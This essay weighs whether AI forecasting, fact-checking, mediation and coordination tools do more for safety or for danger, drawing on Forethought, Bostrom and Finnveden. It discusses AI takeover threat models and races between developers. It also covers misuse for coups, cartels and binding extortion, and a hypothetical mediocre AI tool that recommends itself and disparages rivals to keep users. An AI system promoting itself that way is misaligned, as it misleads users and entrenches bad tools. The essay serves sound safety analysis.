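# Do AI tools for collective reasoning and forecasting do more for safety or for danger?

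## What the question asks and which tools it concerns

AI tools for collective reasoning help people find out what is true, judge what is likely to happen, and agree on what to do. Most run on the same large language models as ordinary chatbots, with extra search, instructions or training. Epistemic tools, such as forecasters, fact-checkers and research assistants, help users find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools, such as mediators, negotiators and treaty monitors, help parties reach, check or keep agreements.

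People who work on AI safety are interested in both because they expect hard decisions to come quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists among the coming dangers AI systems that take control from humans, people who use AI to seize power, and new weapons, all arriving faster than existing institutions can comfortably manage. Good forecasts and quick agreements would help, but good forecasts are just as useful to a hedge fund, an army or a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time). The question is therefore whether these tools help the people trying to contain the dangers more, and sooner, than they help the people who add to them.

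### Four families of tools

Forecasting is the family of tools with the most evidence behind it. An AI forecaster gives probabilities for future events. In July 2026 a writer for the blog Astral Codex Ten asked one whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040, and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The system, made by the company FutureSearch, split the research among several helper programs, read sources on the web, and after five minutes gave a probability of 7%. The forecast listed 212 sources and cost $8. Its reasons were sensible enough: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work have failed, and few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly to prevent a mild illness. A competing system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster put the chance at 5 to 10%.

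Superforecasters are people who have a record of ranking among the most accurate forecasters in scored tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made them known, noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going, which left it unclear what their expertise amounted to (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Hiring superforecasters takes several weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so only a few institutions do it, for a few very important questions. AI forecasters are now about as accurate. In a 2026 tournament, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant margin (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Because AI forecasters cost less, more people can ask for forecasts, and they can ask more often.

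Three similar answers about colds show that the answers agree, but not that they are accurate. The outcome in 2040 will not settle whether 7% was a good forecast, because 7% events sometimes happen. Tournaments therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing and a ceasefire a 30% chance of collapsing. The bill passes and the ceasefire holds. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. Answering 50% both times would score 0.25. If the ceasefire had collapsed, its squared difference would have been 0.49 and the forecaster's score 0.265, slightly worse than answering 50% both times.

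The Brier score rewards honesty. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when the forecaster states the true chance. The second depends only on the event and is large for a close election but almost zero for tomorrow's sunrise, so comparing two forecasters' Brier scores means little unless they answered the same questions.

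Another family of tools covers fact-checking and research synthesis. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a provenance-tracing tool that would let anyone who meets a claim or figure immediately see where it came from and how robust it is. A companion tool would flag sentences that mislead or that misrepresent the work they cite. Both are designs for products that someone might build. Existing assistants can search and summarise sources, as the 212 references on the common cold show, but a long list of sources does not guarantee that each one supports the sentence it is cited for.

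Tools for mediation and negotiation already include the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator trained by researchers at Google DeepMind. It takes a group's written opinions on a social or political issue, drafts a statement of their common ground, collects their criticisms and redrafts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants often moved towards a shared view afterwards. This is good evidence about drafting, but much weaker evidence about bargaining between rivals who have secrets to keep. Forethought has its highest hopes for that kind of bargaining in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which proposes automated negotiators that process confidential information and AI arms inspectors that both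 sides could trust not to leak.

Strategic advice to institutions is the most loosely defined of the families. A planner might ask what would follow if a government restricted exports of computer chips. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes automated scenario planning, in which a system would run hundreds of simulations. Language models would play the main actors, and a "game-master" model would judge the results of their choices. The system would then report how often each outcome occurred and where small changes altered the result. Much of this is conditional forecasting, which means giving a probability for one event on the assumption that another happens. The results are hard to check, since nobody can score a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the game-master would affect every run. Forethought expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main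 users at first, because such tools may need a lot of time and computing power.

### Differential technological development

Some technologies protect against others, so the order in which they arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development. He defined it as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and sensors should be developed before biological weapons. He doubted that any ban on a technology with large commercial potential could be fully effective, but thought that people could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He counted advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, except in the hands of responsible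 countries. He wanted to speed up technologies that "make us smarter individually and collectively", a description that fits epistemic tools fairly well. He also included superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, partly because it could advise on policy.

Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, funders and companies. They propose adjusting the relative timing of technologies that increase risk and three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology modifies the risky one to make it less harmful. A defensive technology lowers the danger without changing the risky technology. A substitute gives similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does in place of coal. The approach needs someone who can foresee what a technology will do and someone who can change when it arrives,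 and they judge both "sometimes viable". Their claims grew more modest with time. The original abstract proposed a principle of responsible innovation, but in the 2023 revision this became one lens among others. The journal version has a new title, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024).

An AI forecaster or mediator does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It changes how fast and how well people do other things, including building dangerous models, rather than making those models safer or stopping attacks.

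Epistemic tools, like many other technologies, are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that well-informed people often find the classification of a technology obvious, yet disagree about which it is. Even a missile shield can serve offence, because an owner less afraid of retaliation may be readier to strike first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools that find software flaws help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation with independent assessors, and wonders whether prediction markets might help with the judging. Epistemic tools could therefore help people decide which technologies to speed up, even if it remains unclear whether the tools themselves should be sped up.

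Much of the recent work leans towards speeding up helpful applications, partly for a practical reason. Forethought points out that one group can often do this by itself, whereas delaying a harmful application may need wide agreement. The programmer Vitalik Buterin's "def/acc", or defensive acceleration, also favours speeding things up. *Beyond Defensive Technology* contrasts it with Bostrom's version, which gave weight to slowing offence too.

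### Why the order of arrival matters

A small calculation shows why relative speed matters. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is due in 24 months and the safeguard against it in 30, and a new tool speeds up work on both. A 20% speed-up means the work runs at 1.2 times its old rate, so 24 months become 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20. Suppose also that a legislature is preparing a law to restrict the capability and needs 22 calendar months with or without the tool.

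| Effect of the tool | Danger arrives (month) | Safeguard arrives (month) | Law takes effect (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 30 | 22 |
| Both 20% faster | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Danger 10% faster, safeguard 40% faster | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22 |
| Danger 40% faster, safeguard 10% faster | 17.1 | 27.3 | 22 |

If the danger and the safeguard speed up equally, the danger still comes first, but the period without a safeguard shrinks from six months to five. Bostrom had this effect in mind when he wrote that superintelligence could shorten the period of vulnerability to nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped offence more than defence. In this example, the safeguard can speed up slightly less than the danger without lengthening the unprotected period. If the danger comes 20% faster, the safeguard needs a boost of only about 15%. For the safeguard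 to come first, its rate must rise to over 1.25 times the danger's (30 ÷ 24 = 1.25), and the 40% in the table is just enough. If the table's two speed-ups are swapped, the unprotected period grows to about ten months. Forethought bases much of its case on such reversals, which are easier when a few months separate one level of AI capability from the next.

The law, by contrast, starts two months early and is two months late after the equal speed-up, although nobody has delayed it and the safeguard is closer than before. Any tool that speeds the danger by more than about 9% makes the law late, so it is late by less than a week even in the row where the safeguard wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about history. If every process sped up equally, the same events would merely happen sooner, but people think at their usual pace and many institutions keep rigid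 schedules. The paper compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Coordination tools might shorten the law's 22 months, however. A mediator that cut more than two months from the consultations would make the law early again after an equal speed-up.

Two formal papers help show how much such arithmetic can establish. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that may start out harmful and become safe as researchers and lawmakers respond, at a rate that can fall as its use grows. Slower scaling then gives them more time to respond and lets people learn about the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines τ_AI as the interval between important capability changes reaching the public, and τ_response as the time society needs to assess and answer each one. When τ_AI is shorter, there is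 a mismatch in timing, but that alone does not prove that safety is falling behind. A change may be small, existing rules may already cover it, or its developer may hold it back until controls are ready. For any of these reasons, the 22-month law could turn out to be unnecessary.

Relative speed still matters once everything has arrived. In the security model of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends heavily on the ratio between how quickly defenders detect intruders and how quickly intruders get past each barrier. A small change in that ratio makes as much difference as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

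### Four ways a tool can matter

AI tools for collective reasoning and forecasting could improve safety by helping powerful people avoid mistakes. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, Lukas Finnveden (2024) argues that most of the risk of AI taking over comes from "unforced errors", because hardly anyone powerful wants it to happen but many underestimate the danger. If a tool corrects them, they may fund safeguards earlier or postpone a dangerous release. Forecasting tournaments can show whether a tool offers better judgement, and controlled experiments can show whether people make better decisions with its help. Neither reveals much about uptake, meaning whether decision-makers use the tool and act on it. Evidence on uptake has to come from deployments and the history of past warnings.

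The same tools may also speed up AI development. A system that can predict which experiment will succeed saves time in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and in safety research, which makes them more reliable, better understood or easier to oversee. Finnveden distinguishes understanding the world from building new technology and tentatively suspects that it is good for AI to be relatively better at understanding. Whether AI can improve at one without improving equally at the other is an empirical question. The most direct evidence comes from measurements of AI research and from tests in which models predict research results, while a good record of forecasting elections provides little evidence.

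Power can shift between actors even if every forecast is right. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power. Its *Design sketches* adds that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, those who can pay for it may outmanoeuvre the rest. Finnveden would like AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get strong tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Formal models of races and markets can show when better information leaves everyone worse off. Observed use by traders, armies and agencies shows who gets the tools first, though much of that use is secret.

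People may also misplace their trust, either by following a confident answer that is wrong or by ignoring a sound one. Experiments in which people get advice from AI, or argue with it, measure this best, because the experimenter usually knows the right answer. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell who is wrong. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The writer, whose movement is putting its money and energy into getting such a treaty, kept hoping, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. That may have been sound judgement or reluctance to accept bad news, but tournaments have scored too few questions of that kind to tell which.

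## The argument that better judgement prevents catastrophic mistakes

Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors". If powerful people would cause a takeover mainly by misjudging the danger, better forecasts and advice should make it less likely.

He writes that his probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) He reasons similarly about extinction, and strongly suspects that the powerful people who do not want it could stop the few who might want it.

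This is one person's estimate, and it assumes that people already judge the risk well, which no single tool could bring about. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% today and would be 10% if all the relevant people were well calibrated. An AI forecaster that reached a third of them and corrected half of each one's error would close a sixth of the calibration gap. If the benefit is proportional, the risk would fall to about 18.3%, which would still be an enormous gain relative to the cost of the software.

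The benefit may not be proportional to the number of people whose judgement improves, though. Correcting most developers achieves little if one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster, but correcting a handful of people could achieve nearly everything if one well-informed regulator is enough to prevent it. The estimated halving also probably overstates the effect of correcting leaders' beliefs alone. A society whose leaders judge AI risk well is likely to have honest advisers and competent regulators too, and these would account for some of the reduction.

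Some supporters of AI forecasting argue more broadly that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes of any kind. Voters could see that a candidate was likely to govern badly, and a company's staff could see that a product would probably do harm. Nobody would foresee everything, but people could still use forecasts to judge which general precautions were worth taking. On this view, organisations with better judgement should also coordinate better and notice an arms race early enough to stay out of it. Supporters usually cite the long decline in violence as societies grew more knowledgeable. This evidence is weak because violence may have fallen for many other reasons, and the danger of a very large war may have grown meanwhile.

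The argument needs several premises, and most of them are open to test.

| Premise | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Few powerful people want a catastrophe | Their conduct, since motives are hard to observe |
| Many of them underestimate the danger | Their past forecasts about AI, compared with events |
| The tools judge the relevant questions better than leaders' existing advisers do | Forecasting tournaments |
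| Leaders consult the tools and act on the answers | Experiments on advice, records of use, case histories |
| Better-informed leaders are able to avert the danger | Models of races, the history of arms control |
| Cautious people gain at least as much from the tools as reckless or hostile people do | Records of who uses the tools, and for what |

All of these are at least partly empirical, but some are much easier to test than others. Nobody can score forecasts of an AI takeover because none has happened, so the claim that leaders underestimate the danger rests on arguments and on their record with smaller questions. If they actually overestimate it, an accurate forecaster would make them less cautious. Accuracy in tournaments may not carry over to questions like these either. Forethought notes that current language models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike those they have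 learned from, and that past frequencies help least with some of the questions that matter most.

### Races between well-informed rivals

People can knowingly do dangerous things. Suppose two AI companies both know that slower work would be safer. Each also knows that if it slows down alone, the other will take its customers and perhaps control of the most powerful technology of the age. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* accepts that without coordination, competitive pressure will probably push developers to go as fast as they can. An accurate forecast would help each company understand this problem, but would not by itself remove the pressure to keep going.

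Finnveden concedes part of this. He worries about ignorance, but also about races whose participants think the difference between winning and losing matters about as much as the difference between losing and an AI takeover. He still thinks information would help. He expects a government that saw a significant chance of takeover to stop the race among its own companies. He is less sure about races between countries, but is "decently optimistic" that the countries would stop if everyone involved put the chance at, say, 20% or more.

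So ignorance and incentives are hard to separate, because a government that races when it perceives a 2% risk might stop if it perceived a 20% risk. Risks between these two are the difficult cases. A company that expects to gain enormously by winning might race even if it correctly estimated the risk at 5%. This would not be a mistake given the company's own goals, but it would expose everyone else to the danger without giving them a share of the gain.

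Whether rivals know each other's beliefs also matters. A country that privately expects disaster may keep racing because it thinks its rival expects victory. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong general records could help align the rivals' expectations if both sides trusted them enough. This could work if the forecast were published, but not if each side received the same forecast in secret, because neither would then know what the other had seen.

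Coordination tools can help where shared information is not enough, because they can change the incentives. In Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor examines one organisation's internal data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterwards the operator deletes the data from the auditor's servers. A company could then agree to slow down if its rival did too, and confirm the rival's slowdown without learning its trade secrets.

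Automated negotiation would help them reach the bargain in the first place. Each side would have an AI delegate that learned its preferences, and a neutral mediator would hear private information from both and search for terms that suited them. This cannot work perfectly. Forethought acknowledges mathematical results showing that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. For example, a buyer who would pay up to 100 might say 80, hoping for a lower price. If the seller's true minimum is 90, they miss a deal that would have suited both.

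The reply is sound in principle, but the tools it needs are the least developed. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today, and expects diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. Confidential monitoring may need large investments that mostly benefit the public, so the market alone may not supply it. If racing is mainly a problem of incentives, better forecasting alone will not reduce it much.

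### Better judgement in the service of bad aims

Good judgement helps people achieve their aims, including harmful ones. People who try to improve institutions' decisions therefore disagree about whether to help all institutions or only those with decent aims. One simple model multiplies the value of an institution's aims by the quality of its decisions. If the aims are harmful, their value is negative, so better decisions lead to more harm.

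Suppose ten institutions make equally good decisions. Nine have mildly beneficial aims, worth +1 each, and one has very harmful aims, worth −12, so their combined effect is 9 − 12 = −3. A tool that makes everyone's decisions 20% better multiplies each institution's effect by 1.2, which lowers the total to −3.6. If the harmful institution's aims were worth −6 instead, the tool would raise the total from 3 to 3.6. Whether a neutral tool is good for the world therefore depends as much on the damage the worst institutions can do as on how many institutions are well-meaning.

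An authoritarian government could misuse forecasts to learn where protests will start and which officials will defect. A company that predicts its customers' behaviour better than they can themselves could take advantage of them when they are least careful. Supporters of the tools tend to answer that the benefits of better government in democracies will outweigh the harm from more effective repression elsewhere, and that regulators with good tools of their own can restrain companies. Both answers are guesses about who will use the tools most effectively.

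Well-meaning institutions might get a head start if new tools spread first through the professional networks of the people who build them. But many harmful organisations are also efficient and quick to adopt technology, and they could buy any tool that is sold openly. Developers could also use their own forecasting tools to judge whether further progress was wise, and stop if it was not, but this would only restrain developers who were already willing to stop.

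Better reasoning might also improve people's aims. Finnveden thinks AI could help with moral deliberation, for instance by showing what a principle would mean in practice or which factual disagreements lie behind a moral disagreement. This would help people who want to examine their values, but it offers little protection against those who do not.

Institutions can also give opponents equal access to advice. Finnveden suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions, and compares it to the US Congressional Budget Office, created in the 1970s partly to make Congress less dependent on the president's budget staff. In a survey he cites, more than thirty economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed. Neutral official forecasting can therefore earn experts' trust, but Congress can still pass a law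 that the office expects to be ruinously expensive.

The objection from bad aims is weaker against the original argument than it first seems. A dictator who wants to rule for decades has as much reason as anyone to avoid an AI takeover, so even a selfish ruler might use good forecasts to prevent one. The same forecasts might also help that ruler stay in power. A tool could therefore lower the risk of takeover but raise the risk of lasting tyranny, and someone who considered only takeover risk would judge it a success.

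### Foresight for those who can pay

Forethought calls its proposed tools for forecasting, scenario planning and intelligence analysis "double-edged swords" that could help unsavoury actors at least as much as society at large. One reason is that if more computing power keeps improving foresight, a rich user can buy more of it, profit from the foresight in markets or politics, and spend the profits on still better answers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this cycle "epistemic power concentration".

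As AI systems take over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Forethought points out that this could remove an advantage that responsible organisations have now. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which these organisations tend to have more of, but anyone can buy computing power.

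A rich user's advantage depends partly on how much there is to know. If the chance of an event is 70% on the available evidence, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A cheap forecaster that says 60% scores only 0.01 worse on average. No amount of spending on the same evidence can improve on 0.21, but better evidence can. Somebody who has seen a company's unpublished accounts or a rival army's orders may correctly put the chance at 95%, for which the expected score is below 0.05. Forethought recognises that people with private information will have a big advantage, and that this advantage will often matter most where others hide the most. It guesses that there is still so much to learn from public information that automated analysis would do more good than harm, but it is not confident.

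The main reply is that the tools should be distributed widely. At a few dollars a forecast, even a town council could afford them. Forethought argues that if many people see similar analyses, it becomes much harder for anyone to manipulate a story or exploit what others do not know. Cheap tools could narrow the gap between the richest users and everyone else, even while the richest keep the best ones. Whether they do depends on how soon accuracy levels off as spending rises and how much private data adds. Tournaments can measure the first but mostly not the second. Forethought's best guess is that the overall effect is positive, though it considers this judgement worth revisiting.

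Forethought's advice for getting the tools built is in tension with the worry about power. It thinks large computing budgets are necessary and recommends seeking support for them from frontier developers, major philanthropists and governments, but some of these are the organisations whose advantage raises that worry. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives evaluate the tools in public. That would help outsiders decide which tools to trust, but would not give them equal access.

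### Cliques, conspiracies and binding threats

Coordination tools that help companies escape a race can also help conspirators. Small groups with clear interests already find it easier than the general public to recognise and act on what they have in common, which is how cartels and oligarchies form. But plotters have trouble trusting one another. An officer who sounds out a colleague about a coup risks arrest if the colleague reports it. A confidential AI intermediary could ask every officer privately and reveal names only once enough had agreed. Forethought's list of possible uses includes price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots, and collusion between AI companies against the rest of society.

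Confidentiality would make a plot safer for the plotters, but it would also let two rival states share secrets for arms control, so removing it has a downside too. Forethought sees a similar problem with a service that would introduce people with compatible wishes. It says open data would invite surveillance and exploitation, while completely private data would shelter criminals, and it has not settled on an answer.

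Tools that make commitments binding carry a different danger. Threats are often unconvincing because carrying them out would hurt the person who makes them. If a country demands money from its neighbour and threatens to shut down the electricity grid they share, the neighbour may refuse, because the country would lose power too. But the country could hand control of the grid to an automated system that nobody can override and that will shut it down unless the neighbour pays. The neighbour would then lose less by paying. Its best defence is to commit first, irrevocably, to never paying, so both have a reason to hurry. If both commit at about the same time, the grid shuts down, although neither wanted that and neither lacked information. Forethought warns of such a race to extort, and also warns that humanity might bind itself to important choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

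Forethought nevertheless favours speeding up some coordination tools, for three reasons. The benefits are very large, and include helping the rest of society organise against conspirators. Somebody will probably build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. Some versions also look hard to misuse, such as open facilitation of group discussions, or widely available software that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company charters.

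The argument that society could organise in its own defence offers limited reassurance. The public usually has more at stake in total than the plotters do, but each member has less, and people cannot organise against a plot that confidentiality has hidden from them. Wealthy actors are also likely to benefit first. Forethought itself says the tools may need a lot of computing power and could by default favour those actors, leaving coordination across whole societies behind. The argument that somebody will build the tools anyway supports influencing their design, but it is a poor reason to want them sooner. The argument for building safer versions is the most persuasive of the three, because it does not depend on good uses offsetting bad ones. However, it supports only a short list of products, not coordination tools in general, and Forethought itself calls speeding them all up "somewhat fraught".

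### Whether good and bad reasoning reinforce themselves

A 2026 essay from Forethought goes beyond individual mistakes and suggests that early improvements or failures in judgement could compound. People with good information and sound methods are better at recognising which new tools to trust, so they choose well and improve further. People with poor information are worse at working out how to improve. The essay cites the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as examples of compounding improvement. Its examples of compounding failure are cults that make members cut contact with sceptical relatives, and Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

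AI also creates feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text generated by earlier ones, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early systems also shape users' expectations, which affect what companies can sell later. Forethought describes "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre tool gains users early and their habit of trusting it prevents better tools from replacing it, especially if the tool recommends itself and disparages its rivals.

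Self-interest can also strengthen the loop. Finnveden observes that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but that ambiguity lets them believe what suits them. He also thinks people will more readily support a new method of inquiry while they still expect it to confirm their views, and may oppose it once it has contradicted them. This is a reason to get rival parties to agree on an AI forecaster before it has given unwelcome answers.

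Other forces work against continued improvement or decline. Deceiving a population takes many willing helpers, and growing distortion tends to provoke opposition. Maintaining good standards takes effort, which people neglect when things are going well. People also adapt: liars grow subtler when audiences get better at catching them, and audiences look for new ways to check claims when trust collapses. Forethought thinks AI could weaken these forces, because automated labour makes it easier to keep pushing in one direction and AI changes conditions faster than people adapt. Both improvement and decline would still have limits, since some things are too uncertain for anyone to foresee and people are not infinitely gullible, although AI could make them easier to deceive by cutting them off from outside sources.

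The strength of these loops matters as much as their existence, because a process can reinforce itself and still level off. If each improvement in people's judgement leads to another half as large, the total effect is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, or twice the first improvement. If each is nine-tenths as large as the last, the total is ten times the first. The process continues until it meets some outside limit only if each improvement is at least as large as the one before. Forethought considers it "decently likely" that reasoning will become much better or much worse than it has ever been, which implies strong loops. The historical examples show that loops exist, but Forethought picked them because they are striking, so they don't measure typical strength.

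AI may also worsen collective reasoning more easily than it improves it. Forethought tentatively suggests that extreme outcomes could be more likely for bad reasoning than for good, since people could drift into closed information bubbles before institutions react. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which its author labels speculative fiction, raises the possibility that AI systems will help people defend false beliefs indefinitely, and that much of this could happen within thirty years. The general concern extends beyond such speculation. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a paper with thirty authors, describes advances in AI as a risk to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

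Parts of the self-reinforcement claim can be measured. Researchers could test whether people who work with a good assistant later become better at choosing sources, or whether they stop checking. They could also see how often users leave a popular tool after a more accurate one appears. If the claim holds, the case for building good tools early is stronger, and a flawed but popular tool would do much more harm than a single bad forecast.

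### Whose reasoning matters most

Forethought leaves open which people need to reason better for things to go well. It distinguishes raising the floor (improving everyone's reasoning) from raising the ceiling (improving the very clearest thinking). A referendum on AI policy depends on how well the public reasons, but a decision about whether to trust a new model to train its successor may depend on a few experts, and on whether anyone has understood the problem.

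Finnveden puts particular emphasis on frontier developers and governments, because they will get the strongest systems first and make many of the critical decisions. He also wants outsiders to be able to verify what those systems report. These aims can conflict. Giving excellent forecasts to a dozen executives and ministers may be the quickest way to prevent a mistake, but it also leaves everyone else less able to notice if those few are acting in their own interests. In one of the bleaker possibilities Forethought describes, elites keep very good information for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else with a distorted picture.

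Reaching even a dozen people is hard. Forethought points out that an organisation rarely adopts a tool just because the organisation would benefit. Someone inside has to want it and stake their reputation on it. That person may be an official who hopes to prevent a disaster, or one who sees that the forecasts would help justify the department's budget.

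## The argument that these tools bring powerful AI sooner

A frontier developer with an excellent forecasting tool could use it to judge whether a planned release is too dangerous. The developer could also use it to estimate which of fifty training experiments is most likely to work, and its researchers would have reason to do that every day. If the tools mainly speed up the building of powerful AI, they leave people less time to prepare for it, even if every forecast is accurate.

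### Bostrom on making people cleverer

This worry predates today's language models. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether raising human intelligence, for instance through genetic selection, would do more to help the people building machine intelligence or those working on the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligence do what its makers want. He says most of his remarks apply equally to non-biological ways of improving people's reasoning, which would include AI tools for collective reasoning and forecasting.

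Bostrom's answer starts from a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in some condition. For example, each year that armed rivals live without a common authority adds to the chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the risk. Faster progress shortens people's exposure to state risks, but he judged these low enough that a decade's delay would add very little danger. He therefore thought speed mattered mainly because it affected how well prepared people would be for the dangerous steps.

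Whether a cleverer society with less time would be better prepared depends on what the preparation involves. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The best preparation would be to learn to live in peace, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting. If being cleverer does little to speed up that kind of learning, the society would get the weapon sooner without being better prepared for it.

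He thought the control problem was different, because nobody can get direct experience of a superintelligence until it is too late, and the work calls for foresight and theory. If AI arrives earlier only because all intellectual work goes faster, people will have done just as much work on control by then, in fewer years. He expected them to have done more, because control research seemed to him to rely less on trial and error than AI development does, and so should benefit more from exceptional ability. Cleverer people are also more likely to notice that the problem needs solving, and should be better at applying the solutions and improvising whatever is missing. He tentatively concluded that cognitive enhancement was desirable.

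The point about noticing the problem has held up well, and Finnveden's case about unforced errors is a version of it. But safety researchers now run many experiments on trained models, so the point about trial and error has not held up well. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on AI tools for existential security, thinks helping them run more would be very useful. These experiments can't start until the model exists, so the researchers need time as well as talent.

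Suppose a tool multiplies the speed of AI development by a and the speed of control research by b. Powerful AI arrives in 1/a of the time, and the amount of control research finished by that date is multiplied by b/a. If the two speed-ups are equal, this factor is 1, which is Bostrom's neutral case. But suppose 40% of the preparation consists of laws, diplomacy and long trials that the tool cannot speed up. Total preparation is then (0.6b + 0.4)/a of what it would have been without the tool. If a and b are both 1.25, this is 1.15/1.25 = 0.92, so people are 8% less prepared when powerful AI arrives. Control research would have to go about 42% faster to offset a 25% speed-up in AI development.

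### Understanding and building

A cleverer person is better at almost everything, but software can be improved at some skills more than others. Finnveden hopes to use this to improve AI at understanding (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) relative to building (coding, AI and biological research, robotics). He gives four reasons to think the two may be separable, and admits that each has exceptions. General models have improved a great deal since he wrote in 2024, and their progress gives some evidence about all four.

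One reason building may outpace understanding is that builders usually find out quickly whether something works. Today's coding agents support this point, since Forethought attributes their skill partly to easy access to ground truth about what works. Strategic advice has nothing comparable, and this difference is bad for safety. If quick feedback makes a skill easier to train, building will improve faster unless someone makes a deliberate effort to help understanding keep up. Forecasting is a partial exception because questions about next month soon have answers. Its success is therefore weak evidence that AI will be equally good at philosophy or at policy for the next thirty years.

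Building is also easier to describe with precise mathematical models. Finnveden considers such models and quick feedback the most important differences, because either one lets people produce many ideas and easily discard the bad ones. Without either, people need judgement they can trust before they see the results. General AI models have become very good at mathematics and programming, but they have also become good at forecasting, which rarely reduces to a formula. AI may therefore improve at both kinds of work together, even if they differ as much as Finnveden thinks, because developers train one model for both.

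The reason that has weakened most is that understanding needs messy evidence from many fields, while technology divides into specialised parts. In 2024 this suggested that understanding might need its own methods. General models with web search now do much of this gathering. The forecast about colds, for example, used 212 sources. Forethought also expects AI to spread knowledge beyond the expert communities that now hold it. This breadth comes largely from general training, which also helps with building technology.

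Finnveden's remaining reason is that understanding is more political. Someone who forecasts the effects of a tax has to correct for partisan sources and their own loyalties, which a battery designer seldom has to do. General AI progress does not solve this problem, because a more capable model can still learn from slanted sources. Finnveden wants independent evaluators to check whether an AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences. Work like this would improve political advice and do little for AI research, so it is one of the better candidates for progress separate from general AI capabilities.

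He also favours scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. He expects it to help understanding more than AI research, because it is most useful where feedback is poor. However, parts of AI research have poor feedback too. No quick test can show which line of research deserves two years of work, so researchers have to rely on taste. A method for teaching models good judgement about foreign policy might also teach them to choose research directions well.

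### Tools with spillovers and tools without

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers this concern separately for each application. Some tools, such as automated negotiators, seem peripheral to AI research. They could hasten powerful AI by adding to excitement about AI and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small compared with the benefits of a well-chosen tool.

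The excitement may matter more than the appendix allows. In a podcast discussion of the paper, Vaintrob's interviewer called hype an underrated driver of technical progress and suggested starting a bubble around a useful application. Vaintrob found this plausible. If a few enthusiasts can start a bubble around fact-checkers, some of the money may well reach the general models that fact-checkers run on.

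Other tools have spillovers, because automating research in one field can help automate it in another. For these, Forethought would compare the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with the expected benefit of delaying powerful AI by not building it. During a delay, researchers could learn more about controlling AI and governments could prepare.

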